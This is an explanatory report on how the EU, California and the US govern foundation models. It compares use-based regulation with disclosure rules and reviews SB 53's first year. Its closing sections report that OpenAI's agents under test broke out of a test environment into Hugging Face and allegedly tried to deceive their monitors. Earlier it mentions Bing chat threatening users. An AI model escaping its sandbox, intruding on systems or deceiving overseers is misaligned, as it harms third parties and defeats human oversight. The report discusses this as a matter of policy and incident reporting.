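# National strategies for governing foundation models, from development to downstream use

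## What a national strategy for foundation models has to cover

A foundation model is a large, general AI model that costs a great deal to train and that companies can adapt to many tasks and products. Within months of its release in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was used in Microsoft's Bing chat, a Duolingo language course and an app for people who are blind or have low vision, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023). A national strategy, which is a government's plan for governing such models, therefore has to cover the company that trains a model, the firms that build on it, and whoever uses what those firms build.

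### Foundation, general-purpose and frontier models

Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" for a neural network trained on broad data at scale that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A narrow system, by contrast, is trained for one task and is difficult to reuse for others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, adds that foundation models need a great deal of data and computing power and can support many different applications.

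EU law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the AI Act's definitions, describes such a model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many kinds of downstream product. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

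"Significant generality" is hard to check, so the Commission added a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetical steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes roughly that much computation. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy and chose it partly because developers can estimate it easily. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold still falls inside it. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret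 the Act authoritatively.

A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. Bommasani and colleagues' examples for March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. Such lists go out of date within months, and legislatures need a test that companies can apply to themselves. California's SB 53, a state law of September 2025 reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. The AI Act does not use the word "frontier". Its nearest equivalent is a model with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them above 10²⁵ FLOP unless the developer can show otherwise. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would thus be presumed to belong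 in the EU's top category but would fall below California's threshold.

The EU and California definitions can both change. The European Commission does not regard "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions.

The AI Act also distinguishes models from AI systems (*Recital 97*). GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines a model with a chat window, stored conversations and filters. Rules for models apply to the developer, so a country that also wants to regulate a hospital's use of AI needs rules for systems.

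### One model on its way to a patient

Suppose a developer trains a foundation model, perhaps with computing power and some of the data supplied by other companies. The developer, or a cloud company acting as host, then offers the model to customers, either as a download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model without holding a copy. A small firm fine-tunes the model, training it further on material from one field, in this case clinical letters, and builds it into software that drafts discharge summaries. A hospital buys the software, a doctor checks and signs each draft, and a patient goes home with a list of her medicines. These layers follow the Ada Lovelace Institute's sketch of the supply chain. The institute notes that every real chain differs somewhat, and sometimes one company does nearly everything.

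The AI Act's definitions fit this chain fairly well. The developer is a "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The firm is a "downstream provider" because it integrates the model into a system, and a downstream modifier because it also retrains the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that the firm takes on a model developer's duties only if its changes are significant. The hospital is the deployer. The patient is the person most likely to be hurt and has probably never heard of the developer, but she is not on the Act's list of "operators", which covers makers, sellers, importers and professional users.

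Suppose a firm builds hospital software on a foundation model, and the software produces a sheet with the wrong dose. The mistake may come from the model's original training data, the clinical letters the firm used, the firm's software, or a doctor who signed the sheet without reading it. The hospital sees the error, but only the developer knows how the model was trained, and the developer doesn't see how the hospital uses it. The firm knows its own data and depends on the developer's documentation for everything before that. The AI Act therefore requires developers to keep documentation for downstream companies. A national strategy also has to decide who passes information from the hospital back to the developer and the regulator.

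### Development, release and downstream use

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the long first round of training that gives the model its general abilities, and as including everything the developer later does to the model. Developers have to plan and reserve computing power before that run starts, so they can usually tell in advance that a model will cross a compute threshold. The AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, so authorities can learn about a powerful model before it exists.

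Release is the moment when the developer first makes the model available to others. Downstream use is everything other organisations then do with it.

| Stage | Who decides | Main decisions | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Developer | Data, amount of computation, safeguards, security of the parameters, use by the developer's own staff | Theft of the parameters; harm from internal use |
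| Release | Developer, host | Whether to release, to whom, through an API or as a download, with what documentation | Publication of the parameters |
| Downstream use | Downstream modifier, deployer | Which tasks, what further training, how closely people check the output, when to stop | Injury to people; dependence on one supplier |

A developer can reverse most development decisions while it keeps the model to itself, because it can retrain or delete the model. If the model is stolen, the developer can no longer reverse them, so SB 53 covers the security of unreleased parameters as well as the risks of a developer's internal use.

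Control over a model after release depends mostly on how it is released. A developer that offers a model through an API can change it overnight or switch it off. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, stays in circulation whatever the developer later decides. The AI Act defines "recall" as returning a system to its provider or disabling it, and "withdrawal" as keeping it off the market, but both work only if someone can reach the copies.

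The hospital is better placed in principle, because it can go back to summaries that doctors write themselves if its contract allows this and staff still have the time and the habit. Going back can't undo a wrong dose that a patient has already taken. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists technical lock-in as a risk for public bodies and advises them to compare a foundation model with older, better-tested tools before they buy.

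Bommasani and colleagues draw on the early history of the internet to argue that first choices, in policy as well as engineering, shape what remains possible later. A poor early rule can therefore have effects as lasting as those of having no rule.

### A strategy, a statute and a promise

A national strategy sets goals and ranks them for cases where they conflict, as safety and speed of adoption sometimes will. It assigns the work to institutions, gives them money and staff, and sets the order of the measures and the dates for reviewing them. A statute is narrower and creates duties with penalties attached. A voluntary framework is a promise that a company or group of companies publishes and can later rewrite.

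A country can have some parts of a strategy without the others. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compared six countries and the EU in February 2025. Canada had an AI safety institute, but its AI bill had failed in committee. Britain had its AI Security Institute, but its approach to regulation remained non-statutory. In SB 53, the California legislature noted that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but it found the reporting too uneven to protect the public and made the frameworks compulsory for the largest companies. In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

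A national strategy has to cover institutions and budgets, which readers of statutes tend to miss. A duty to submit test results achieves little if the agency receiving them has nobody who can interpret them. The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the firm's lawyers expect Congress to ask what the centre's mission now is and how changes in leadership and staffing have affected its capacity and independence. They expect similar questions about the federal cybersecurity agency, where cuts have coincided with a surge in AI-enabled attacks.

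### Labels and bans

The measures in a strategy are of two broad kinds, which Casper and colleagues explain with examples from food regulation. Substantive rules limit what a manufacturer may put in a product, such as by banning an ingredient. Process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts, leave the recipe to the manufacturer but let shoppers, doctors and regulators see what is in the product.

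A substantive rule for foundation models would forbid developers to release a model with certain capabilities, or forbid a hospital to let a model choose doses unsupervised. Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for process regulation. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks and let outsiders do the same, document security measures, and report incidents promptly. The list also includes protection for whistleblowers and a public institute that studies the risks.

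If nobody knows whether an ingredient is harmful, that is a reasonable ground for not banning it yet and a good reason to list it on the label. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that limited scientific understanding can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules. They note that a company wrongly covered by a registration rule only has to fill in some unnecessary forms. This argument is persuasive for registration but less so for outside audits, which take time and require access to the model, and the paper gives no cost figures to settle the matter.

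Some rules combine process and substance. A law that requires developers to test a model before release is a process rule. If the law also forbids release when the model fails, it becomes a substantive rule, even though the test is the same.

### What counts as evidence

Evidence-based policy means letting the best available evidence guide public decisions. In medicine, the phrase has a strict sense, in which researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group and see who does better. The US Congress applied the broader idea to government in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which requires federal agencies to plan what they need to find out and to appoint officials responsible for evaluation. Trials of foundation models are much scarcer. A hospital could randomise which doctors use the discharge software, but a trial is far harder to run on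 a model that millions of people receive on the same day and that its developer keeps altering. No one can ethically run a trial on a harm such as a biological attack. Bommasani and colleagues stress that methods for testing models are also immature, so they count simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harm. They also recommend evidence-generating policy, meaning rules and programmes whose main purpose is to produce information for later decisions.

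### Where things stand in December 2026

In the EU, duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, simplified how the AI Act applies but did not change its definition of a general-purpose AI model. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that centres on internal and external auditors, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Binding duties on developers come from states such as California, because the outgoing Republican-led Congress declined to pass restrictions,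 according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), who think the states may still move faster. The president has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan bills but does not predict their scope or timing.

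## The case for regulating harmful uses and waiting for evidence of new risks

People well outside the Trump administration also make the argument behind its reluctance to restrict AI developers. On this view, a government should police harmful uses of AI with existing laws and agencies, and write new rules for the models themselves only once someone has shown that the models create a new risk.

Martin Casado, who invests in AI companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that the United States should depart from its existing rules only after it understands what dangers AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* on the prediction that AI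 will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people and organisations will keep control of it. IBM wants rules that focus on deployers. Governor Gavin Newsom used part of the argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk, and the White House used most of it in its advice to Congress in March 2026.

Some advocates of this approach have money at stake. Casado told a conference that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should not drive the conversation (Fortune, 2024). IBM builds foundation models. Their interests are a reason to check their factual claims, particularly about cost, but their reasoning should be judged on its merits.

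### Harm depends on use

IBM's Christina Montgomery (2023) asked a US Senate committee for the strictest rules on the riskiest uses of AI, because a chatbot that recommends restaurants affects society differently from a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job. The same foundation model could be used for both.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea to deliberate misuse. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password. The attacker searches social media for an employee who has revealed too much, asks a model to write a persuasive email, and uses the stolen password to get into the company. The model receives only the request for the email, which could as easily come from a marketing department, so it cannot refuse attackers without also refusing marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be on the target's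 side, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They still favour training models to refuse harmful requests because it deters casual offenders, but they expect determined ones to get round it.

SB 1047 took the opposite approach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers of very large models would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control. A new state board would have overseen them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and training computation, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that it would have imposed stringent standards on large models even for trivial uses, while missing small specialised models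 that might be just as dangerous.

A writer in Lawfare responds by comparing AI models to aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies and also regulates who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land. The harm an aircraft does depends on its use too, but that is no reason for regulators to ignore its design. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a model developer can't foresee every setting in which people will use a general model, so it can't take responsibility for the risks of each one. That is a good reply for the hospital software that drafts discharge summaries, since the developer knows nothing about the ward. It is weaker for an ability such as finding flaws in other people's software, which a developer can test for without knowing who the customers will be.

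Deployers have the reverse problem, because they know the ward but can't inspect the model. Tech Policy Press' *Looking Beyond the Black Box* gives scores from an index of developers' openness. Developers that share weights and code averaged 53% on questions about how they built their models, while closed developers averaged 9%. The scores seem to date from 2023, and practice may have changed, but a hospital with a closed supplier still depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose.

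Supporters of this position mostly accept some duties for developers, though far fewer than SB 1047 imposed. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to regulate use but make an exception for transparency requirements. IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models* puts transparency first among its requests, and the Daily Tribune (2025) lists accountability for AI's creators, as well as its deployers, among the company's three tenets.

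### What existing law covers

Much of the law that a use-based strategy needs is already in force. Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* reports Krishna's point that banking regulators never treated AI as a separate technology and were always going to regulate what banks did with it. Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* notes that discrimination law still applies to an employer that uses AI to choose staff. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* says that criminal, consumer protection and antitrust law also apply, and calls for enough funding to enforce them.

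Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest example of this approach. American regulators imposed light rules, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke a company's licence. Cruise, which had deployed aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. A sample of four companies is too small to prove that safety led to success, but the threat of revocation clearly mattered.

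Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the car was at fault. When a teenager becomes depressed after years of scrolling, it is very hard to say how much the recommendation algorithm contributed, and researchers still disagree. Existing law helps little if nobody can connect an injury to a particular use. Narayanan and Kapoor propose gathering evidence early and requiring openness in new AI sectors. This is sensible, but a government then has to act before it has proof of harm, at least to collect the evidence.

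The position is harder to defend when an accident involves no customer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A duty on deployers would not have applied, because there was no deployer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that US state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. Defenders of use-based rules can answer that breaking into computers is already illegal, and that better security at the target helps against any intruder. But both answers leave developers to decide what precautions to take during testing.

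A review in Jotwell observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Newsom acted on the same distinction, signing more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI in the month before his veto.

### Rules that come too early

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that regulation will fix categories in law before anyone knows which ones make sense. A law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though one insurer uses it to refuse claims and another to read scanned forms. A law that classes every decision as either automated or not could discourage companies from trying forms of human supervision in between. a16z similarly argues that even the definition of AI is unstable, so rules on development are easy to evade and soon out of date.

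American history offers some support for this approach. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once treated strong encryption as a danger. It restricted exports, proposed a back door for investigators and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The first draft of a 1995 Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

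Delay can also entrench early decisions. When a government writes no rules, companies make the first choices, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that these are hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of cars illustrates the danger, since for decades society did not regard safety as the manufacturer's job. They accept that regulation can also help a technology spread, as happened when a US law gave electronic signatures legal force in 2000. Their argument about frozen categories is therefore a strong objection to licences and fixed lists of risky sectors, but a much weaker one to a duty to report accidents.

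### What rules cost small firms

Opponents of rules on development also say that such rules favour big companies, which can afford the lawyers. Inquirer Business published the view that licensing AI risks regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. a16z contends that legal uncertainty already discourages open-source releases and pushes new builders towards Chinese models.

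The evidence on cost is thin. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. The conflict sounds real, but the example concerns online safety laws and includes no cost estimate.

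CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is a forecast for the federal budget and does not estimate what a firm with ten employees would spend on compliance. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, so a firm must follow far fewer rules than the number of bills suggests.

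A better study would compare the hours and fees that small firms spent under one law with those of similar firms in a state without it. It would also have to separate direct costs from those that suppliers pass on. SB 53 covers only developers of the largest models, so a start-up that builds on someone else's model has no direct duties under it as a frontier developer, though it could still pay more for the model or lose access to it.

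The complaint about small firms is also in tension with Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. A rule limited to the largest models spares small developers but misses dangerous small models. Extending the rule to those models would also cover small developers.

### Marginal risk, with numbers

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose a criminal gang spends a month trying to trick office workers into giving up their passwords. Twenty people fall for it when the gang writes every email by hand, and 100 do when a new AI model writes them. Compared with a world without AI, the model has added 80 victims, not 100, because the gang was already catching 20.

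If the gang could already download an older model that would have led to 90 victims, the new model adds only 10. If employers then install filters that stop nine out of ten of these emails, the older model leads to 9 victims and the new one to 10, so the new model adds only one.

| Compared with | Victims without the new model | Victims with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails written by hand | 20 | 100 | 80 |
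| An older model | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| An older model, with better filters | 9 | 10 | 1 |

A regulator deciding whether to block the new model should look at the 10 victims it adds, since blocking it would leave the gang with the older one. A government deciding whether AI-assisted fraud needs a policy at all should look at the 80 victims that AI adds in total. A government that looks only at the effect of each release can miss how much the total has grown. If each new model added 10 victims, no single release would look alarming, yet eight releases would take the gang from 20 victims to 100.

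Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy", and gives the example of internet worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The 80 extra victims might not count under this definition, because phishing is an old crime. A government that adopted this definition might do nothing about a large increase in a familiar harm while it waited for a new kind.

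Casado cites past alarms that proved false as evidence. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models have since been in use for years with, he says, little effect on the threats people face. Others expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 US presidential election, and he saw no meaningful example of this. These are fair points against confident prediction, but they date from December 2024 and offer little evidence about models released since. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share much of his outlook, now accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, at least for a while.

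Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of producing evidence on those who want restrictions, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. But they also describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals use AI, and note that the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. A lack of evidence may therefore only mean that nobody has looked, so they want governments to monitor AI's uses and failures.

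### Resilience while the evidence comes in

Waiting for evidence of new risks would be reckless if a country did nothing in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single barrier, which fails once someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. If many products depend on the same few models, they also share those models' flaws, just as Windows computers in the 2000s shared the flaws that worms exploited.

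There is a precedent in software security. Fuzzers are programs that find flaws by feeding software streams of odd input. They have for years worked on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. In biology, an attacker who gets information from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances, whether or not the attacker has used AI.

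Their list also includes early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection, which they think would help whether AI develops slowly or fast. They favour open model releases and a variety of regulators, but admit these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

The main weakness of this approach is that resilience is hard to deliver. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are badly defended, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that US governments have invested too little in protecting them. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. The cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency are a poor sign. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release could give defenders some extra time. But if open models are only months behind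 the best closed ones, as they believe, that time would help a hospital only if it had the staff to repair its systems.

### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) turns much of this position into a legislative programme. It advises Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. The framework still allows for some scrutiny of frontier models, since it calls for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand them.

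Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the four-page document "thin on details". The document doesn't specify how much evidence would justify a new rule, so a government can't use it to decide when to stop waiting. It also divided people who had used similar reasoning. Newsom's spokesperson accused Trump of trying to "gut laws in California that keep our residents safe", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Newsom had written in his veto message that California must not wait for a major catastrophe, and a year later the state enacted SB 53.

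Within three months, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*, Trump had also changed course on oversight of foundation models, and a draft bill proposed $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) shows that no part of the framework's plan to override state laws had been enacted by late November. The Democratic sponsor of what is now the leading House bill instead wants a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place.

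## The case for disclosure rules that produce evidence

A government that waits for evidence of new risks needs someone to collect it, and the company that trained a foundation model has most of the information about that model. Some researchers conclude that the first rules should require disclosure. Developers would have to document, publish and report, and legislators would decide on stricter rules after reading the results.

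*Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) makes the general case that AI policy should rest on evidence, and warns that the policy process is too messy for this to happen by itself. Arvind Narayanan is one of its twenty authors, so this camp overlaps with the one that wants to regulate uses. All three leaders and both lead writers of the California report are also authors, and that report came out only six weeks earlier. Largely the same people wrote both documents, so they shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

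### California's eight principles

Governor Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues offered eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

Four of them are general advice. Two are the points about early choices and a broad view of evidence. In the other two, Bommasani and colleagues recommend targeted measures that balance AI's benefits against its material risks, and thresholds that fit the purpose of each rule.

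Companies should publish facts about their systems to standards that policymakers set, because the industry has no settled norms of its own. It discloses little about where it gets its data, how it secures and tests models, or what happens after release. Independent reviewers should check what companies publish. Staff who report a danger need legal protection, and outside researchers need a safe harbour, a promise that a company won't sue them or close their accounts for testing its models in good faith.

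The last of the four is a system for reporting harm after release, since even a perfectly designed safety policy will let some harm through. In the discharge sheet example, the hospital would report the wrong dose to a regulator, who could check whether other hospitals had the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues think existing agencies could handle many of these reports under their current powers. Legislators could use the rest to see where no agency has the power to act.

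### Fifteen objectives

Casper and colleagues are more specific about who would have to write what. Their fifteen objectives for process rules, sorted here by what each supplies, are these:

| What it supplies | Objectives |
|---|---|
| A public body that can interpret the results | An AI governance institute |
| Basic facts about each advanced model | Registration with the government; intended uses and scale; the computing power used, its provider and its location |
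| An account of the risks | The developer's own assessment; an independent assessment; a plan for reducing risks to society; monitoring after release; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| Ways to use the documents | Full copies for the authorities and redacted ones for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Clues when something goes wrong | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

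Most of the measures on the list are documentation requirements, and Casper and colleagues argue that these would change companies' behaviour. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's worried email may be used in court. Ford lost a well-known case in 1981 after its staff had discussed risks in documents that the other side could obtain. Companies therefore have a reason not to document risks unless the law requires it. Once the documents exist, the public and the courts can see which developers take fewer precautions than their competitors, which makes carelessness expensive.

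This mechanism works only if courts can make the comparison, and in February 2025 none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined gave courts that power. The EU met nine of the fifteen objectives in full and five in part. The US federal government had an institute and stalled proposals on registration and computing power.

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that these rules would burden developers by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding requirements, such as risk assessments. That is a good response, but it also means that a law would change little at first in the companies that matter most. The benefit would come later, when the law prevented one of them from dropping a practice.

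### How high to set the bar, and who is asking

The disagreement between the two groups starts with *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which seventeen of the twenty *Science* authors published online in 2024. It argued that the risks used to justify a "highly committal" policy, one that is costly or hard to reverse, should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues don't think a lack of evidence is reason enough to reject a rule, even a substantive one.

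Casper and colleagues favor such rules because the available evidence is skewed. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. Subtle social bias is harder to measure than explicit slurs, so researchers know less about it. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Companies also fund or employ many of the researchers, and the tobacco industry spent years calling for more research.

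In practice the two groups now want much the same things. The 2024 article also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. They also found its four milestones too vague to be useful. One was a taxonomy of risks, which a database arguably already provided. The groups still differ on how much evidence a rule requires, and this will matter when the reports come in, because they will probably be ambiguous. A high bar would rule out acting on an ambiguous report. Casper and colleagues would let a legislature act on what is reasonable in the circumstances, a test they take from a former head of research at British American Tobacco.

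They also accuse the 2024 article of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that it did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs, all of which regulation might affect. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and described the piece as their personal views, but it did not name the companies. The Carnegie Endowment's web page for the *Science* paper lists three companies co-founded by Ion Stoica, one of the five.

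The charge seems fair, since readers of an article about how soon to regulate an industry should know which authors have a stake in it. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, also worked on the California report, Li as a co-leader and Liang as a senior adviser. But an author with a motive to delay regulation can still be right about evidence, and these authors had endorsed registry and incident-reporting requirements that might apply to their own companies.

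### What SB 53 asks for

California turned much of this programme into law with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Singer had reason to welcome the law, since he was a lead writer of the California report. Some of the law's main duties apply to all frontier developers, and others only to "large" ones, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

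| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add the results of their risk assessments | The public |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
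| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |

The law centres on the safety framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must show how the developer follows national and international standards, who inside the company is responsible, how the company protects the parameters of unreleased models, and how it would respond to an incident. The transparency report lists a model's intended uses, its restrictions, and the languages and kinds of input it handles.

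The law leaves the content of the safety framework largely to the developer. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a company must describe how it assesses its risk thresholds and reduces the risks, and it must put the framework into practice. It can choose how cautious its thresholds are. A company that fails to publish or report, or that makes materially false statements about its compliance, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

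Whistleblowers have stronger rights because they can go to court themselves. A developer may not retaliate against a protected employee who discloses a catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the employee must first show that a violation is more likely than not, and the company must then prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. A judge who orders the company to stop can also make it pay the employee's legal fees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Companies must tell these employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

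SB 53 has two notable gaps when measured against the fifteen objectives. First, it drops the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying. Large developers only have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part (Reason Foundation, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*). Second, the law gives the public no right to sue over a missing or misleading document, so the courtroom comparison that Casper and colleagues rely on can only happen if the attorney general brings a case.

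### The first year

In February 2026, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Ten months later, there is enough evidence for a provisional view of the published frameworks, but the confidential filings are much harder to assess from outside.

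OpenAI is the best-documented case. In May it published a Frontier Governance Framework that promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each risk would get a level from one to three, which would determine the safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such levels in the documents OpenAI released with its next three major models, the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, argues that SB 53 lets companies write their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

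OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed those models under its Preparedness Framework, a separate policy that it regards as the basis of its approach to severe risks. OpenAI says the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices match what regulators ask for. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "critical", and was candid in publishing it. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. By September, the public wanted to hear about that risk most, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July.

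The July break-in also exposed problems with the incident reporting rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says a reportable incident has to involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, which the law sets at the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in with no known injuries would not normally qualify. National Law Review lists one more trigger, a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The state alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive their monitors, so OpenAI may have had to report the break-in. A rule that leaves this unclear for the year's most prominent AI incident needs rewriting, and in September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose a wider definition.

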